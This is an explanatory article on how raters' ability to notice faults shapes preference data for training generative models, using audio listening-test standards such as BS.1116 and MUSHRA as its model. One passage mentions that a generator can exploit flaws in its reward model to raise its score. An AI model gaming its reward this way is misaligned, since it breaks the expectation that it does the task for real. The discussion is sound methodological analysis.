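# How rater expertise shapes human preference data for generative models

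## How human comparisons train a generative model

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request, called a prompt. It is first trained to imitate a very large body of existing material. This makes its output fluent but not reliably helpful, accurate or safe, so companies usually add a stage in which people, called raters, compare the model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce outputs more like the ones they chose. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It cannot correct faults that the raters overlook, and people differ a great deal in which faults they are able to notice.

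### From a choice to a score

Comparing two outputs is easier than writing a good one. Most people can say which of two poems they like better, even if they could not write a first-rate poem themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity rarely have one correct answer for a model to copy.

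A preference pair records one such choice. It contains the prompt, the output the rater chose and the output the rater rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as the president as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer.

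Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen answer in a pair is often only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. Raters may also mark how strongly they prefer one answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but training normally uses only which answer the rater preferred. The pair does not record the rater's reason for the choice.

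The rule that turns these choices into numbers comes from food research. Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry published it in 1952 for tasters who compared samples two at a time, although, as Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, acknowledged, Zermelo had proposed it for chess results in 1929. Scoring scales had served tasters badly. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quotes two researchers who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick", because the gap between two samples shrank as soon as a third, better sample stood beside them. The Bradley-Terry model needs no scale. It gives each output a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

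P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. The formula can also describe a rater whose judgment varies at random: each output has a fixed score, a random disturbance shifts it at the moment of judging, and the rater picks the output with the higher total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those above, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out.

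### From the score to a changed model

Nobody observes the hidden scores. A reward model estimates them: it takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Engineers usually build one from a language model, replacing its final layer with a layer that outputs a score, and then fit it to the preference pairs. For each pair they compute a loss,

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and adjust the model's parameters to make the average loss smaller. Suppose that the model at first scores the rejected output one point above the chosen one. The formula then gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Once training has reversed the gap, the probability is 73% and the loss 0.31. Over thousands of pairs these adjustments raise the scores of whatever features the chosen outputs tend to share.

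Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described OpenAI's InstructGPT, the version that became the standard recipe. They hired about 40 raters to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. Collection was fast because a ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by raters whose data was left out of training.

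The generator comes next. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the generator's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Raters take no part in this loop. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so the reward model stood in for the 40 people throughout. It is an imperfect stand-in, and a generator under pressure to raise its score can drift into outputs that exploit the imperfections. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise the average of

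r(x, y) − τ · KL(new generator ‖ old generator),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's probabilities have moved from where they started. A larger τ keeps it closer to home. The effect of the whole procedure was large: raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method is not peculiar to text, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lays out the same steps for diffusion models, a family that includes many image generators.

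*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of the same name, which trains the generator directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. At the best solution of the penalised problem above, the score gap r(A) − r(B) is proportional to how much more the new generator favours A over B than the old generator did, measured in log-probabilities. Engineers can therefore put that quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the score gap.

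### One scoring function for everybody

The score r depends on the prompt and the output but not on the rater. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the formula implicitly treats all raters as sharing one preference mechanism, so that they disagree only by chance. If that were true, a company could average out the disagreement by buying more labels. But they say raters also differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores. Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula, so it has the same problem.

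If 73% of the labels for a prompt favour output A over output B, the fitted score gap is 1 whether every rater would pick A 73% of the time or 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Even if the 27% who pick B are the only raters who noticed a mistake in A, the reward model still scores A higher, and adding a thousand raters from the same pool would only make the estimate more precise.

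Bradley and Terry's 1952 data show how pooling can hide a disagreement. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. Using the ratings in Bradley's retelling, the formula gives the first judge a 90% chance of preferring diet 2 to diet 1, and the second judge a 36% chance. Pooling the two gives 63%, which describes neither judge. A test on the pooled data finds no sign that diet matters (a chi-square statistic of 1.07, where 5.99 is the usual threshold). The same kind of test for disagreement between the judges gives about 8.5, so diet did matter, but differently to each judge.

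A single score also has to cover many qualities. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, plus the rater's culture and the interface. Some newer versions of the formula add a term for each rater, which the standard version lacks.

### Expert-only errors

The pork data do not show why the judges disagreed. One may have been less able to taste differences, or both may have tasted the same things and liked different ones. Bradley recognized the first possibility in 1953, warning that the presence of a real difference between samples is confounded with the tasters' acuity. To detect differences, he recommended three to ten good judges who had shown that they could repeat their judgements, but to find out what consumers like, he wanted a large untrained panel that represented the market. A rater who answers "which output is better?"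 for a generative model is often detecting differences and expressing a preference in the same answer.

An expert rater is someone who has demonstrated that they can detect the faults relevant to the task, whatever their credentials, and a naive rater is someone who has not. An expert-only error is a fault that expert raters usually notice and naive raters usually miss.

A standard example in audio is pre-echo, a faint smear of noise that compression can leave just before a sharp sound such as a castanet click. Many people don't notice it, but a listener who knows what to listen for does, and may find it hard to ignore afterwards. In 1997, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) recommended that data on such small impairments come only from people who are expert at detecting them.

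A program with a security hole can still work on every ordinary input. If it pastes a user's text straight into a database query, for example, a hostile input can make it expose the database. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how well programmers spot several kinds of fault. Three programmers from a team of 18 compared each pair of programs, and the researchers scored the majority vote. The vote scored 84.9% on correctness, checked by running tests, but only 59.7% on security, checked by an automatic code analyser. The programmers had called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure, and each tie earned half a point. When they did see a difference, they were right roughly 87% of the time, so most of the shortfall came from differences they did not see.

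The equivalent in prose is the cliché. A story in which a character releases a breath she didn't know she was holding may strike an occasional reader as vivid. An editor who has seen the phrase four times that morning reads it as a sign that the author was writing without thinking. This example is less clear-cut than the other two because an editor may notice that a phrase is stock without minding, though readers can't mind that a phrase is stock unless they notice it.

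Expertise in this sense depends on the kind of fault as well as the rater. Two-thirds of the 18 programmers held computer science degrees, and nearly all had more than two years' experience. As a group they judged correctness well but security poorly, and none reported low confidence on either. The InstructGPT raters had passed a screening test, but it measured sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups. By the definition above, they were naive about subtle bugs and flawed proofs.

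### Why two raters disagree

When two raters compare the same pair of outputs and choose differently, one may have been careless, one may have been unable to see a fault, or the two may want different things from an output.

Careless raters skip paragraphs, misread instructions or click just to get to the next item. They tend to answer differently when shown the same pair again, so repeating pairs exposes the problem. Their lapses may not always cancel out, which would make the problem more serious. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some flips are bound to happen whenever a panel shrinks, but the average rating also moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, which is harder to attribute to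 chance. The researchers argue that some of the inconsistency comes from people who aren't lazy but have no opinion on the question and answer only because the form requires it.

A rater who cannot see the fault may still be conscientious. The programmers in the security test spent about nine minutes on each efficiency or security task, compared with 6.8 minutes on each correctness task, so haste is a poor explanation for their lower score. Such a rater can also pass a repetition check by consistently choosing the tidier-looking program. Agreement between raters does not prove much either, because raters who all miss the same fault can still agree with one another. The raters whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without screening agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters, at 72.6%.

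Even when two raters have all the relevant information, they can still disagree because they value different things, without either being mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements in two preference datasets by cause and found that raters differed over answer length, format, personal taste, and whether and how the model should refuse a request.

Existing classifications of rater disagreement tend to leave little room for raters who lack the expertise to notice a fault. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal, from personal beliefs and experience. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) has four categories: the rater did not follow the instructions, the instructions were unclear, the item lacked necessary information, or the answer depended on values and assumptions.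 A missed security hole fits none of these well, because the instructions may be clear, the rater may be diligent, and the information is in the code for anyone able to read it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) makes a more useful distinction, between random and systematic variation. Missed faults and differences in values are both systematic, so they are easy to confuse.

A company that mistakes raters' failure to notice a fault for a difference in values will accept the naive majority's "preference" for insecure code, while one that makes the opposite mistake will overrule people who simply like short answers. The simplest way to tell them apart is to point out the fault and ask again. Raters who missed it will often switch. Those who saw it and did not care have no reason to, although some will switch just to oblige the person asking.

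Ordinary preference pairs don't include this second question. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that when raters are of different hidden types, no finite number of pairwise choices can identify the mix of types, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Even rankings can only reveal that the types exist. To find out which raters can detect the fault, someone has to give them an item known to contain it and see whether they catch it.

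## How listening tests find out whether a listener can hear the fault

Audio engineers check whether the listener can hear the fault on almost every trial of a listening test. The engineers who developed this check were testing codecs, programs that shrink a recording by discarding the parts of the sound that people are least likely to miss. A good codec leaves faults so slight that many listeners hear nothing wrong, so a verdict of "no difference" can mean either that the listener couldn't hear the fault or that there was none. The Swedish Broadcasting Corporation devised a test that distinguishes these cases. According to *Methods for Quality Assessment of Low Bit-Rate Audio Codecs*, organisers used it in three large tests for the MPEG audio group and in a very extensive series for an international radio committee. In 1994 the ITU's radiocommunication sector, ITU-R, made the method an international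 standard, BS.1116. The current version is *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015).

### One trial

The listener sits alone in a quiet room and can play three versions of a short excerpt, labelled A, B and C. The listener knows that A is the original recording. Either B or C is the same original, called the hidden reference, and the other is the version that has gone through the codec. A computer shuffles B and C for each trial, and neither the listener nor the supervisor knows which is which. The excerpt usually lasts 10 to 25 seconds, and the listener can replay it as often as they like and switch between versions in about 40 milliseconds. Fast switching matters because people soon forget the fine detail of a sound.

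The listener then grades B against A, and C against A, to one decimal place:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | Imperceptible |
| 4.0 | Perceptible, but not annoying |
| 3.0 | Slightly annoying |
| 2.0 | Annoying |
| 1.0 | Very annoying |

One of the two versions is the original, so the listener must give one of them 5.0, and ITU-R's model instructions allow only one 5.0. Some cautious listeners who hear a trace of a fault would otherwise give both versions 5.0 to avoid committing themselves, and the rule forces them to guess. The programmers in the security test could call a tie, so their answers don't show whether some of them half-noticed the flaw.

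A listener who thinks the coded version sounds better than the original must still mark it down to between 4.0 and 4.9, because any audible difference from the original counts as an impairment. Grades at the top of the scale therefore depend only on whether the listener heard a difference, which an ordinary preference pair mixes up with whether they liked it. Lower grades also depend on taste, because the listener has to decide how annoying a fault is.

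Listeners first spend up to three hours learning what the codecs' faults sound like. Each test session contains 10 to 15 trials and lasts no more than half an hour. Listeners then rest for at least as long as the session took, because tired people miss faults.

### Testing the listener

For each trial, the organisers subtract the grade of the hidden reference from the grade of the coded version. This difference grade is negative if the listener correctly picked out the coded version and positive if they mistook the reference for it. For example, a listener who gives the coded version 4.3 and the hidden reference 5.0 has a difference grade of −0.7, while one who gives the coded version 5.0 and the hidden reference 4.8 has a difference grade of +0.2.

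Someone who is guessing will be wrong about as often as right, and their difference grades will average out near zero. Someone who can hear the faults will have a negative average. A one-sided t-test decides whether the average is far enough below zero to rule out luck. It divides the mean difference grade by its standard error:

t = mean(d) / (s / √n),

where d stands for the difference grades, s for their standard deviation and n for the number of trials.

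Suppose a listener's difference grades over ten trials are −0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.6, −0.4, 0.1, −0.7, −0.2, −0.5 and −0.1. The mean is −0.30, the standard deviation is about 0.30, and t is about −3.2. With ten trials, a guesser has a 5% chance of a t below −1.83, so this listener passes comfortably. A test that only counted right answers would have narrowly failed them, because they chose the wrong version twice and guessing gives eight or more right answers out of ten 5.5% of the time. They pass the t-test because it also uses the size of the grades, and both mistakes were small.

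Another listener's difference grades are 0.4, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1. Five are positive and five are negative. The mean is exactly 0, so t is also 0. The listener fails, and the organisers discard that listener's data.

If the test also includes five trials in which the codec's fault is obvious to anybody, and the guesser gives each a difference grade of −3.0, the guesser's mean falls to −1.0 and t to about −2.6. That is below the threshold of −1.76 for 15 trials, so the guesser passes without detecting any subtle faults. The same five trials move the good listener's t only from −3.2 to −3.5, so two people with very different abilities end up with similar scores.

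For this reason ITU-R tells organisers to leave easy items out of the t-test, and suggests removing those whose average difference grade across all listeners is between −2.0 and −4.0. These items still count in the results for the codecs. A large number of items on which the codec is perfect can have the opposite effect, making a good listener look like a bad one, because nobody can do better than guess on them. Organisers may leave those out of the t-test too.

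### Whom the organisers may drop

ITU-R's BS.1116 allows post-screening, which means deciding after the test, by a stated rule, whose judgements to keep. Organisers may drop a listener who can't tell the coded version from the hidden reference, but ITU-R forbids dropping one for disagreeing with the panel's average, which it calls "never justifiable".

Suppose nine of ten listeners hear nothing wrong with a codec, while the tenth hears pre-echo on every castanet click and gives difference grades around −1.5. A rule that excludes listeners who disagree with the majority would remove the only person who heard the fault, and the codec would appear perfect. But if the tenth listener can consistently tell the coded version from the hidden reference, the fault is audible, even though the other nine missed it. Preference data has no hidden reference, but control pairs, which are comparisons with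 a known right answer, can do a similar job.

ITU-R applies this rule even if a listener identifies the coded version on every trial and then always grades it 1.0, "very annoying", however slight the fault. Such grades are clearly odd, but organisers who remove data because it looks odd are shaping the result to fit their expectations. ITU-R briefly considers an exception for a single, extreme case, but then forbids removal, with "NOT" in capitals. In a panel of adequate size, one such listener has little effect on the result. Organisers who distrust the data as a whole have to run the entire test again with new listeners.

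In trials of the codec that became AAC, nearly a third of the listeners failed the t-test, meaning that by this measure they did no better than chance. Kirby and Watanabe (1996) described the trials, held at the BBC in England and at NHK, the Japanese broadcaster, in *Report on the Formal Subjective Listening Tests of MPEG-2 NBC*. All 56 listeners worked professionally in audio, and most of those at the BBC had taken part in earlier codec tests. Each trained for half a day on the faults in question before grading 44 coded excerpts. The t-test removed 9 of the 32 listeners at the BBC and 8 of the 24 at NHK.

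Whether a listener passes depends on how consistent their grades are as well as on the average. One BBC listener failed with a mean difference grade of −0.31, while another passed with a mean of −0.24. The first listener's grades were scattered almost three times as widely, so their average could easily have been luck.

The mean difference grade works out at −0.47 over all 32 BBC listeners and −0.62 over the 23 who passed the screening, so including the nine who failed would have made the faults seem about a quarter smaller. Some of that gap comes from the screening itself, which removes people for having averages near zero and so excludes a few unlucky listeners who did hear something. It also lets through about one in twenty of those who are only guessing.

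ITU-R also lets organisers screen listeners beforehand, using hearing tests or their record in earlier experiments. This saves time but can narrow the panel too much. It also relies on ability shown earlier, whereas the t-test uses the trials that produced the results.

### When nobody hears a difference

The t-test works only if there is something to hear. If every listener's difference grades for a codec average zero, the codec may be transparent, meaning that nobody can distinguish its output from the original. The same grades could also result from listeners who weren't good enough, loudspeakers that masked the fault, or excerpts that were too easy for the codec.

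Organisers can reduce the last risk by choosing excerpts that strain the codec. ITU-R calls these excerpts critical material and assigns the search for them to people who already know what faults to expect. For the BBC and NHK tests, four specialists went through 94 excerpts and kept ten, including castanets, a harpsichord, a glockenspiel and a pitch pipe. The ten also included speech and dense orchestral music, but codec faults tend to be easier to hear on sharp attacks and pure tones.

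To rule out the other explanations, organisers add anchors, which are deliberately degraded items of known quality. For tests of apparently perfect codecs, ITU-R requires anchors that earlier research has shown experts can detect and inexpert listeners can't. An anchor that everybody hears would be little evidence that the panel can hear subtle faults. Organisers scatter the anchors unpredictably among the real items. If every listener identifies them, the panel was able to hear subtle faults in that room on that equipment, and its failure to hear any in the codec is evidence that the codec is transparent. If some listeners miss the anchors, the result is inconclusive, and the organisers must replace those listeners and repeat the test.

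Kirby and Watanabe nearly ran a test without enough items to check whether listeners could hear faults. During selection, it became clear that nearly all the coded excerpts would be of high quality, so the organisers added four items that had earned middling grades in 1994, without telling the selection panel. Listeners at both sites marked them down, some to well below 4.0, which showed that the tests could reveal faults of that size. This was a weaker check than the one ITU-R describes, because nobody had established that inexpert listeners would miss the faults in these four items.

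A null result can also come from too small a panel. ITU-R's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), the companion standard for audio of middling quality, discusses this problem. Suppose a codec lowers grades by 0.2 on average, and difference grades vary between listeners with a standard deviation of 0.5. A panel of 20 would find a significant effect slightly more than half the time, and a panel of 40 about 80% of the time. If the organisers used this calculation in advance to choose the panel size, a null result is good evidence against an effect as large as 0.2. Otherwise, it is weak evidence. But the calculation assumes that the listeners can hear the fault. If they can't, the true average difference is zero and even a panel of a thousand will find nothing, so a convincing null result needs both the calculation and the anchors.

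Even good anchors can only test for faults that somebody already knows about. In 1991 Swedish Radio ran the official tests of codecs for digital broadcasting, using the hidden-reference method with 60 expert listeners and over 20,000 trials, and concluded that the codecs were good enough. Bart Locanthi, an American engineer, asked for a tape of the coded music and almost at once heard a steady 1.5 kHz tone that shouldn't have been there. Swedish Radio's staff could hear the tone after he pointed it out. When asked how they had missed it, they said that Locanthi "knew what to listen for". Stereophile described the episode in *The AES Workshop on Data Compression* (1992) and again in a separate column.

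Stereophile, an audiophile magazine, was unsympathetic to blind tests, and its reporter was working from memory and notes, so some details may be wrong. Neither account explains why 60 people missed the tone. Still, the story is believable, and the t-test would not have prevented such a miss. A listener who reliably hears pre-echo will pass the test but may never have thought to listen for a faint whistle.

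### Several systems on one screen

BS.1116 suits faults that are hard to detect. It works badly for finding the least bad of several codecs when everyone can hear their faults, as with early internet radio. The listener compares each codec only with the original, so two poor codecs may both get 2.0 from someone who could easily tell which was better by hearing them side by side.

ITU-R's standard for this case, BS.1534, is better known as MUSHRA, for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". The listener sees a row of sliders on a screen, one for each version of the same ten-second excerpt, and can switch between any of them and the labelled original. A test of eight codecs has 11 sliders, because the hidden reference and two anchors each get one. ITU-R advises against more than 12. The scale runs from 0 to 100 in five equal bands, marked bad, poor, fair, good and excellent.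 Listeners tend to form a rough impression first, then rank the versions, then choose scores.

The two anchors are copies of the original with the high frequencies filtered out. The low anchor keeps only what lies below 3.5 kHz and sounds roughly like an old telephone line. The mid anchor keeps everything below 7 kHz, which leaves speech clear but dulls cymbals and the hiss of an "s". They give the scale two fixed points, ideally 20 to 30 points apart, and they help to expose listeners who aren't doing the task. Organisers exclude a listener who does either of these things on more than 15% of the test items:

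- grades the hidden reference below 90
- grades the mid anchor above 90

A test with eight codecs should have about 12 excerpts, and 15% of 12 is 1.8. A listener can therefore make one mistake of either kind, but not two of the same kind.

ITU-R makes an exception when more than a quarter of the listeners grade the mid anchor above 90 on an excerpt. It then suspects the excerpt, and organisers shouldn't exclude anybody because of it. A solo double bass, for example, has little sound above 7 kHz to lose. The exception is sensible when the panel is good, but if more than a quarter of the listeners are inattentive, it protects them, because their own grades cause the excerpt to be discounted.

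The mid anchor in a MUSHRA test is made with a 7 kHz low-pass filter, and the loss of treble is easy to hear. ITU-R assumes that listeners in these tests can easily hear what is wrong and struggle only to decide how much it matters. Someone who rates the mid anchor at 95 has probably lost concentration or has a broken headphone. Screening out listeners who give such ratings is a good way to catch careless ones, but it shows little about who would notice a subtler fault such as pre-echo.

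ITU-R treats unusual grades much as it does in BS.1116. Organisers flag a grade that lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the grades for that item. To find the cause, they check a recording of the session or ask the listener whether they meant to give that grade. They may delete the grade only if it was a mistake, and they must report the deletion.

Sometimes the grades split into two groups. ITU-R gives a formula for spotting this:

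b = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))),

where n is the number of grades, g their skewness (how lopsided they are) and k their excess kurtosis (how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve). In a large sample, grades spread evenly over the scale give b = 5/9, and grades split equally between 40 and 80 give b = 1. Anything above 5/9 suggests two or more camps, which the organisers should analyse separately. Had Bradley and Terry's pork tasters come in two large groups instead of as two individuals, this is the sort of check that would have stopped anyone from averaging them.

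Listeners who all hear the fault can still disagree in their ratings. AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* says listeners agree on what counts as excellent or bad but use the middle of the scale differently, particularly when they have to choose between two kinds of damage, such as distortion and missing treble. A textbook section, *Confounding Factors in Subjective Evaluations*, cites a study in which listeners disagreed over how much weight to give different faults, and warns that individual preference affects the results even of BS.1116 tests. Screening is meant to check whether listeners can hear the fault, so it doesn't remove these disagreements.

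MUSHRA grades also depend on the other codecs on the screen. Listeners tend to spread their grades over the whole scale whatever they are given, so a mediocre codec gets higher grades when the others are worse. This is the same "rubber yardstick" problem found with food tasters. *MUSHRA–1S* (2025) proposes reducing the effect by showing one codec at a time alongside a constant reference and anchor, although listeners then can't compare codecs directly. Kirby and Watanabe may have met something similar under BS.1116. One of their four added items, a pitch pipe, had been the best of the coded pitch pipes in 1994. Two years later the same recording received the lowest average of all 44 items, and BBC listeners graded it significantly more harshly than their predecessors had. Kirby and Watanabe had no clear explanation but thought that the higher general quality of the later test might be responsible.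 Because grades depend on context, ITU-R warns organisers not to use additional anchors to convert grades from one test into those of another.

If most MUSHRA grades fall between 80 and 100, the test may be invalid. ITU-R lists naive listeners first among the likely causes.

### Measuring a listener without a right answer

ITU-R's exclusion rules for MUSHRA tests catch only gross failures, so it also wants organisers to use experienced listeners. It defines experience by two measurable skills. Discrimination is the ability to tell different items apart, and reliability is how closely a listener repeats the same grade for the same item. *eGauge* (Lorho, Le Ray and Zacharov, 2010) introduced a way to calculate both, and ITU-R's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (BS.2300, 2014) sets out a revised version.

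Each listener has to grade every item at least twice. An analysis of variance then splits the variation in that listener's grades into the mean square between items, which measures how far apart they place different items, and the mean square error, which measures how far apart they place repeats of the same item. Discrimination is the mean square between items divided by the mean square error. Reliability is the typical spread of the whole panel's grades divided by the listener's own mean square error, so it rises as the listener's grades for repeats of the same item get closer together.

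Here are three invented listeners who each grade four coded versions twice:

| Listener | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Mean square between items | Mean square error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20, 24 | 40, 44 | 60, 64 | 80, 84 | 1,333 | 8 | 167 |
| Tom | 60, 62 | 62, 60 | 60, 62 | 62, 60 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Raj | 20, 80 | 70, 30 | 50, 90 | 40, 60 | 200 | 900 | 0.2 |

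Ines hears four distinct levels of quality, and hears the same four when the test is repeated. Raj's grades are close to noise. Tom's repeated grades are closer together than Ines's, which makes his reliability four times hers, but he can't tell the versions apart at all. A check that measured only consistency across repeated items would rank him first.

To find out what counts as a good score, the method compares real grades with scrambled ones. A computer shuffles the codecs' labels within each round of grading, so that a grade no longer belongs to the version that earned it, and recalculates discrimination and reliability. It does this 150 times for each listener. The scrambled scores give a threshold that ITU-R calls the noise floor, and a listener below it is doing no better than random ratings would. Plotting reliability against discrimination and drawing in both thresholds divides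 the panel into four groups:

| | Reliability below threshold | Reliability above threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination above threshold** | Naive: train, exclude | Experienced: include |
| **Discrimination below threshold** | Naive: train, exclude | Naive: train, exclude |

Raj belongs at the bottom left and Tom at the bottom right. The top left is for people who use the whole scale and separate good versions from bad ones, but don't repeat their grades consistently. One passage in BS.2300 seems to exclude only listeners who fail on both measures, but the table of actions and the final instructions exclude anyone who fails on either.

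The method also calculates a third number, agreement, which measures how close a listener's grades are to the panel's average. Organisers look at it but don't use it to decide whom to exclude. As under BS.1116, a listener who discriminates well and grades consistently stays in, even if they disagree with the rest of the panel.

The t-test in BS.1116 depends on knowing which version is the original. eGauge needs only repeated grades, so it could work for things that have no original, such as stories or pictures. But it doesn't show whether a listener is right. If Ines had graded the four versions in reverse, calling the worst one excellent, her discrimination would still be 167. It would also be high if she had noticed only that some versions were slightly louder. The method identifies people who respond consistently to something in the items, and organisers still have to establish that it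 is the fault they care about.

### Whom the results describe

According to ITU-R, the result of a BS.1116 test strictly holds only for the listeners who took part. Testing more listeners makes it reasonable to extend the result to other experts, and 20 is often enough when the organisers control conditions tightly. ITU-R says the result is "not primarily intended for extrapolation to the general public".

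A broadcaster is still choosing a codec for the general public, so it needs a reason to test with experts. Kirby and Watanabe give the usual one, which is that a listening test lasts hours but people will use the codec for years. ITU-R adds that most inexperienced listeners grow more sensitive to faults after frequent exposure. On this view, an expert panel predicts what ordinary listeners will eventually notice. That is plausible for a fault that occurs in every broadcast, but much less so for one that can be heard only in a quiet room on a recording of solo castanets. A BS.1116 result can't show whether ordinary listeners would learn to hear a fault, because they weren't in the test.

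Even two panels of screened experts can differ. At the BBC, the codec running at its lower data rate of 256 kbit/s was rated significantly worse than the three others, with a mean difference grade of −0.73. At NHK it scored −0.33 and wasn't significantly different from any of them. The results from the two sites differed too much for the analysts to combine the data. The listeners may have been the cause, since most at the BBC came from sound production and most at NHK from engineering, but the rooms and loudspeakers were different too.

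Expertise doesn't automatically carry over from one test to another. As codecs improve, fewer people can hear the remaining faults, and a listener who passed when the faults were coarser may now be guessing. ITU-R lets organisers accept a person's data in one experiment and reject it in the next. Even within a single test, a listener can pass by hearing the faults in the weaker codecs but be unable to distinguish the best one from the original. Their grades for that codec are noise, and can hide a difference that others heard.

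As a remedy, ITU-R outlines a procedure of repeated t-tests. Before each test, organisers delete more of a listener's most negative difference grades, which belong to the faults that listener found most obvious. The listener from the worked example would pass the first round, because the eight grades left after deleting −0.7 and −0.6 still give a t of about −2.3, against a threshold of −1.89. When ITU-R published the proposal, it was still investigating how far the deletions should go.

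## Where expert and naive listeners disagree about audio

Companies test audio equipment with expert listeners but sell it mostly to people without that training. Researchers have therefore often given both groups the same test to see whether expert ratings predict everyone else's. When the systems differ clearly, the two groups usually rank them in much the same order, although naive listeners give higher scores and are less consistent when they rate the same audio again. The two groups agree less about individual clips and small faults.

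### Loudspeakers

*Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (Olive, 2003) compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones over 18 months. The untrained listeners were audio salespeople, marketing staff, professional equipment reviewers and college students. Everyone rated the same four loudspeakers on an 11-point scale, using four pieces of music. Nobody knew which loudspeaker was playing, and a machine moved each one into the same position (Olive, 2008, *Part 1- Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?*).

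All the groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order. They preferred the ones that reproduced low, middle and high frequencies most evenly, both straight ahead and off to the side. The trained listeners gave lower ratings overall.

The groups differed much more in how well they did the task. Olive scored each listener with an F statistic, the ratio called discrimination in eGauge. *Part 2* (2008) of the same account gives each group's average as a percentage of the trained listeners' average. Audio retailers reached 35%, professional audio reviewers 20%, marketing staff 10% and students 4%. The students tended to give all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings.

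Olive concluded that a company can safely assume the general public shares trained listeners' preferences. The students' low F statistic reflected faint, noisy preferences rather than different tastes, and they agreed with the experts once Olive averaged enough of their ratings. Olive reports that some researchers treat one trained listener as statistically equivalent to eight or more untrained ones. That equivalence only makes sense if each untrained listener hears at least a little of the difference, which is a reasonable assumption for loudspeakers because a loudspeaker affects the sound of every note it plays.

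### How experts listen to codecs

*Audio quality evaluation by experienced and inexperienced listeners* (Schinkel-Bielefeld, Lotze and Nagel, 2013) reports MUSHRA tests of five codecs of widely varying quality, with 13 experienced and 11 inexperienced listeners. The two groups usually ranked the codecs the same way. Inexperienced listeners disagreed with one another more about the poorer codecs, and they gave higher scores to everything except the hidden reference, by at least 10% according to Schinkel-Bielefeld's summary, *audio quality assessment*.

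The researchers could map one group's marks onto the other's with a z-transform, which subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

z = (mark − group mean) / group standard deviation.

So the groups differed mainly in which part of the scale they used and how much of it. The transform doesn't explain the difference. Inexperienced listeners may have heard less of the damage, or they may have heard all of it and minded it less.

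The way the two groups listened suggests that the inexperienced listeners did hear less. In a MUSHRA test, listeners can loop a short passage. Experienced listeners set more than twice as many loops as inexperienced ones, switched between codecs more often and spent longer on the high-quality codecs, where the faults are hardest to find. Schinkel-Bielefeld (2016) adds in *Training listeners for multi-channel audio quality evaluation in MUSHRA* that experts concentrate on shorter passages and go back to the reference more often. This is a sensible way to look for faults such as pre-echo, which may occupy a tiny fraction of a ten-second excerpt. A listener who loops the half-second around a castanet click can compare it with the original almost immediately, while one who plays the whole excerpt has to remember the click until it comes round in the next version.

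People can learn this technique. Schinkel-Bielefeld gave listeners without a technical background general advice, experts' notes on where to listen and what the fault sounded like, and feedback after each rating. The listeners improved during the session and kept the improvement when they repeated the test without the notes and when they moved on to new recordings. They also set more loops and returned to the reference more often. Experts therefore differ from other listeners in these tests at least partly because they have a habit of searching for faults.

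Looping short passages also creates disagreement among the listeners who do it. In a later analysis, Schinkel-Bielefeld found that, for some recordings, listeners who looped different passages gave significantly different ratings. Two experts can therefore disagree about a codec because they examined different half-seconds of the same recording.

### Hearing the same faults and weighing them differently

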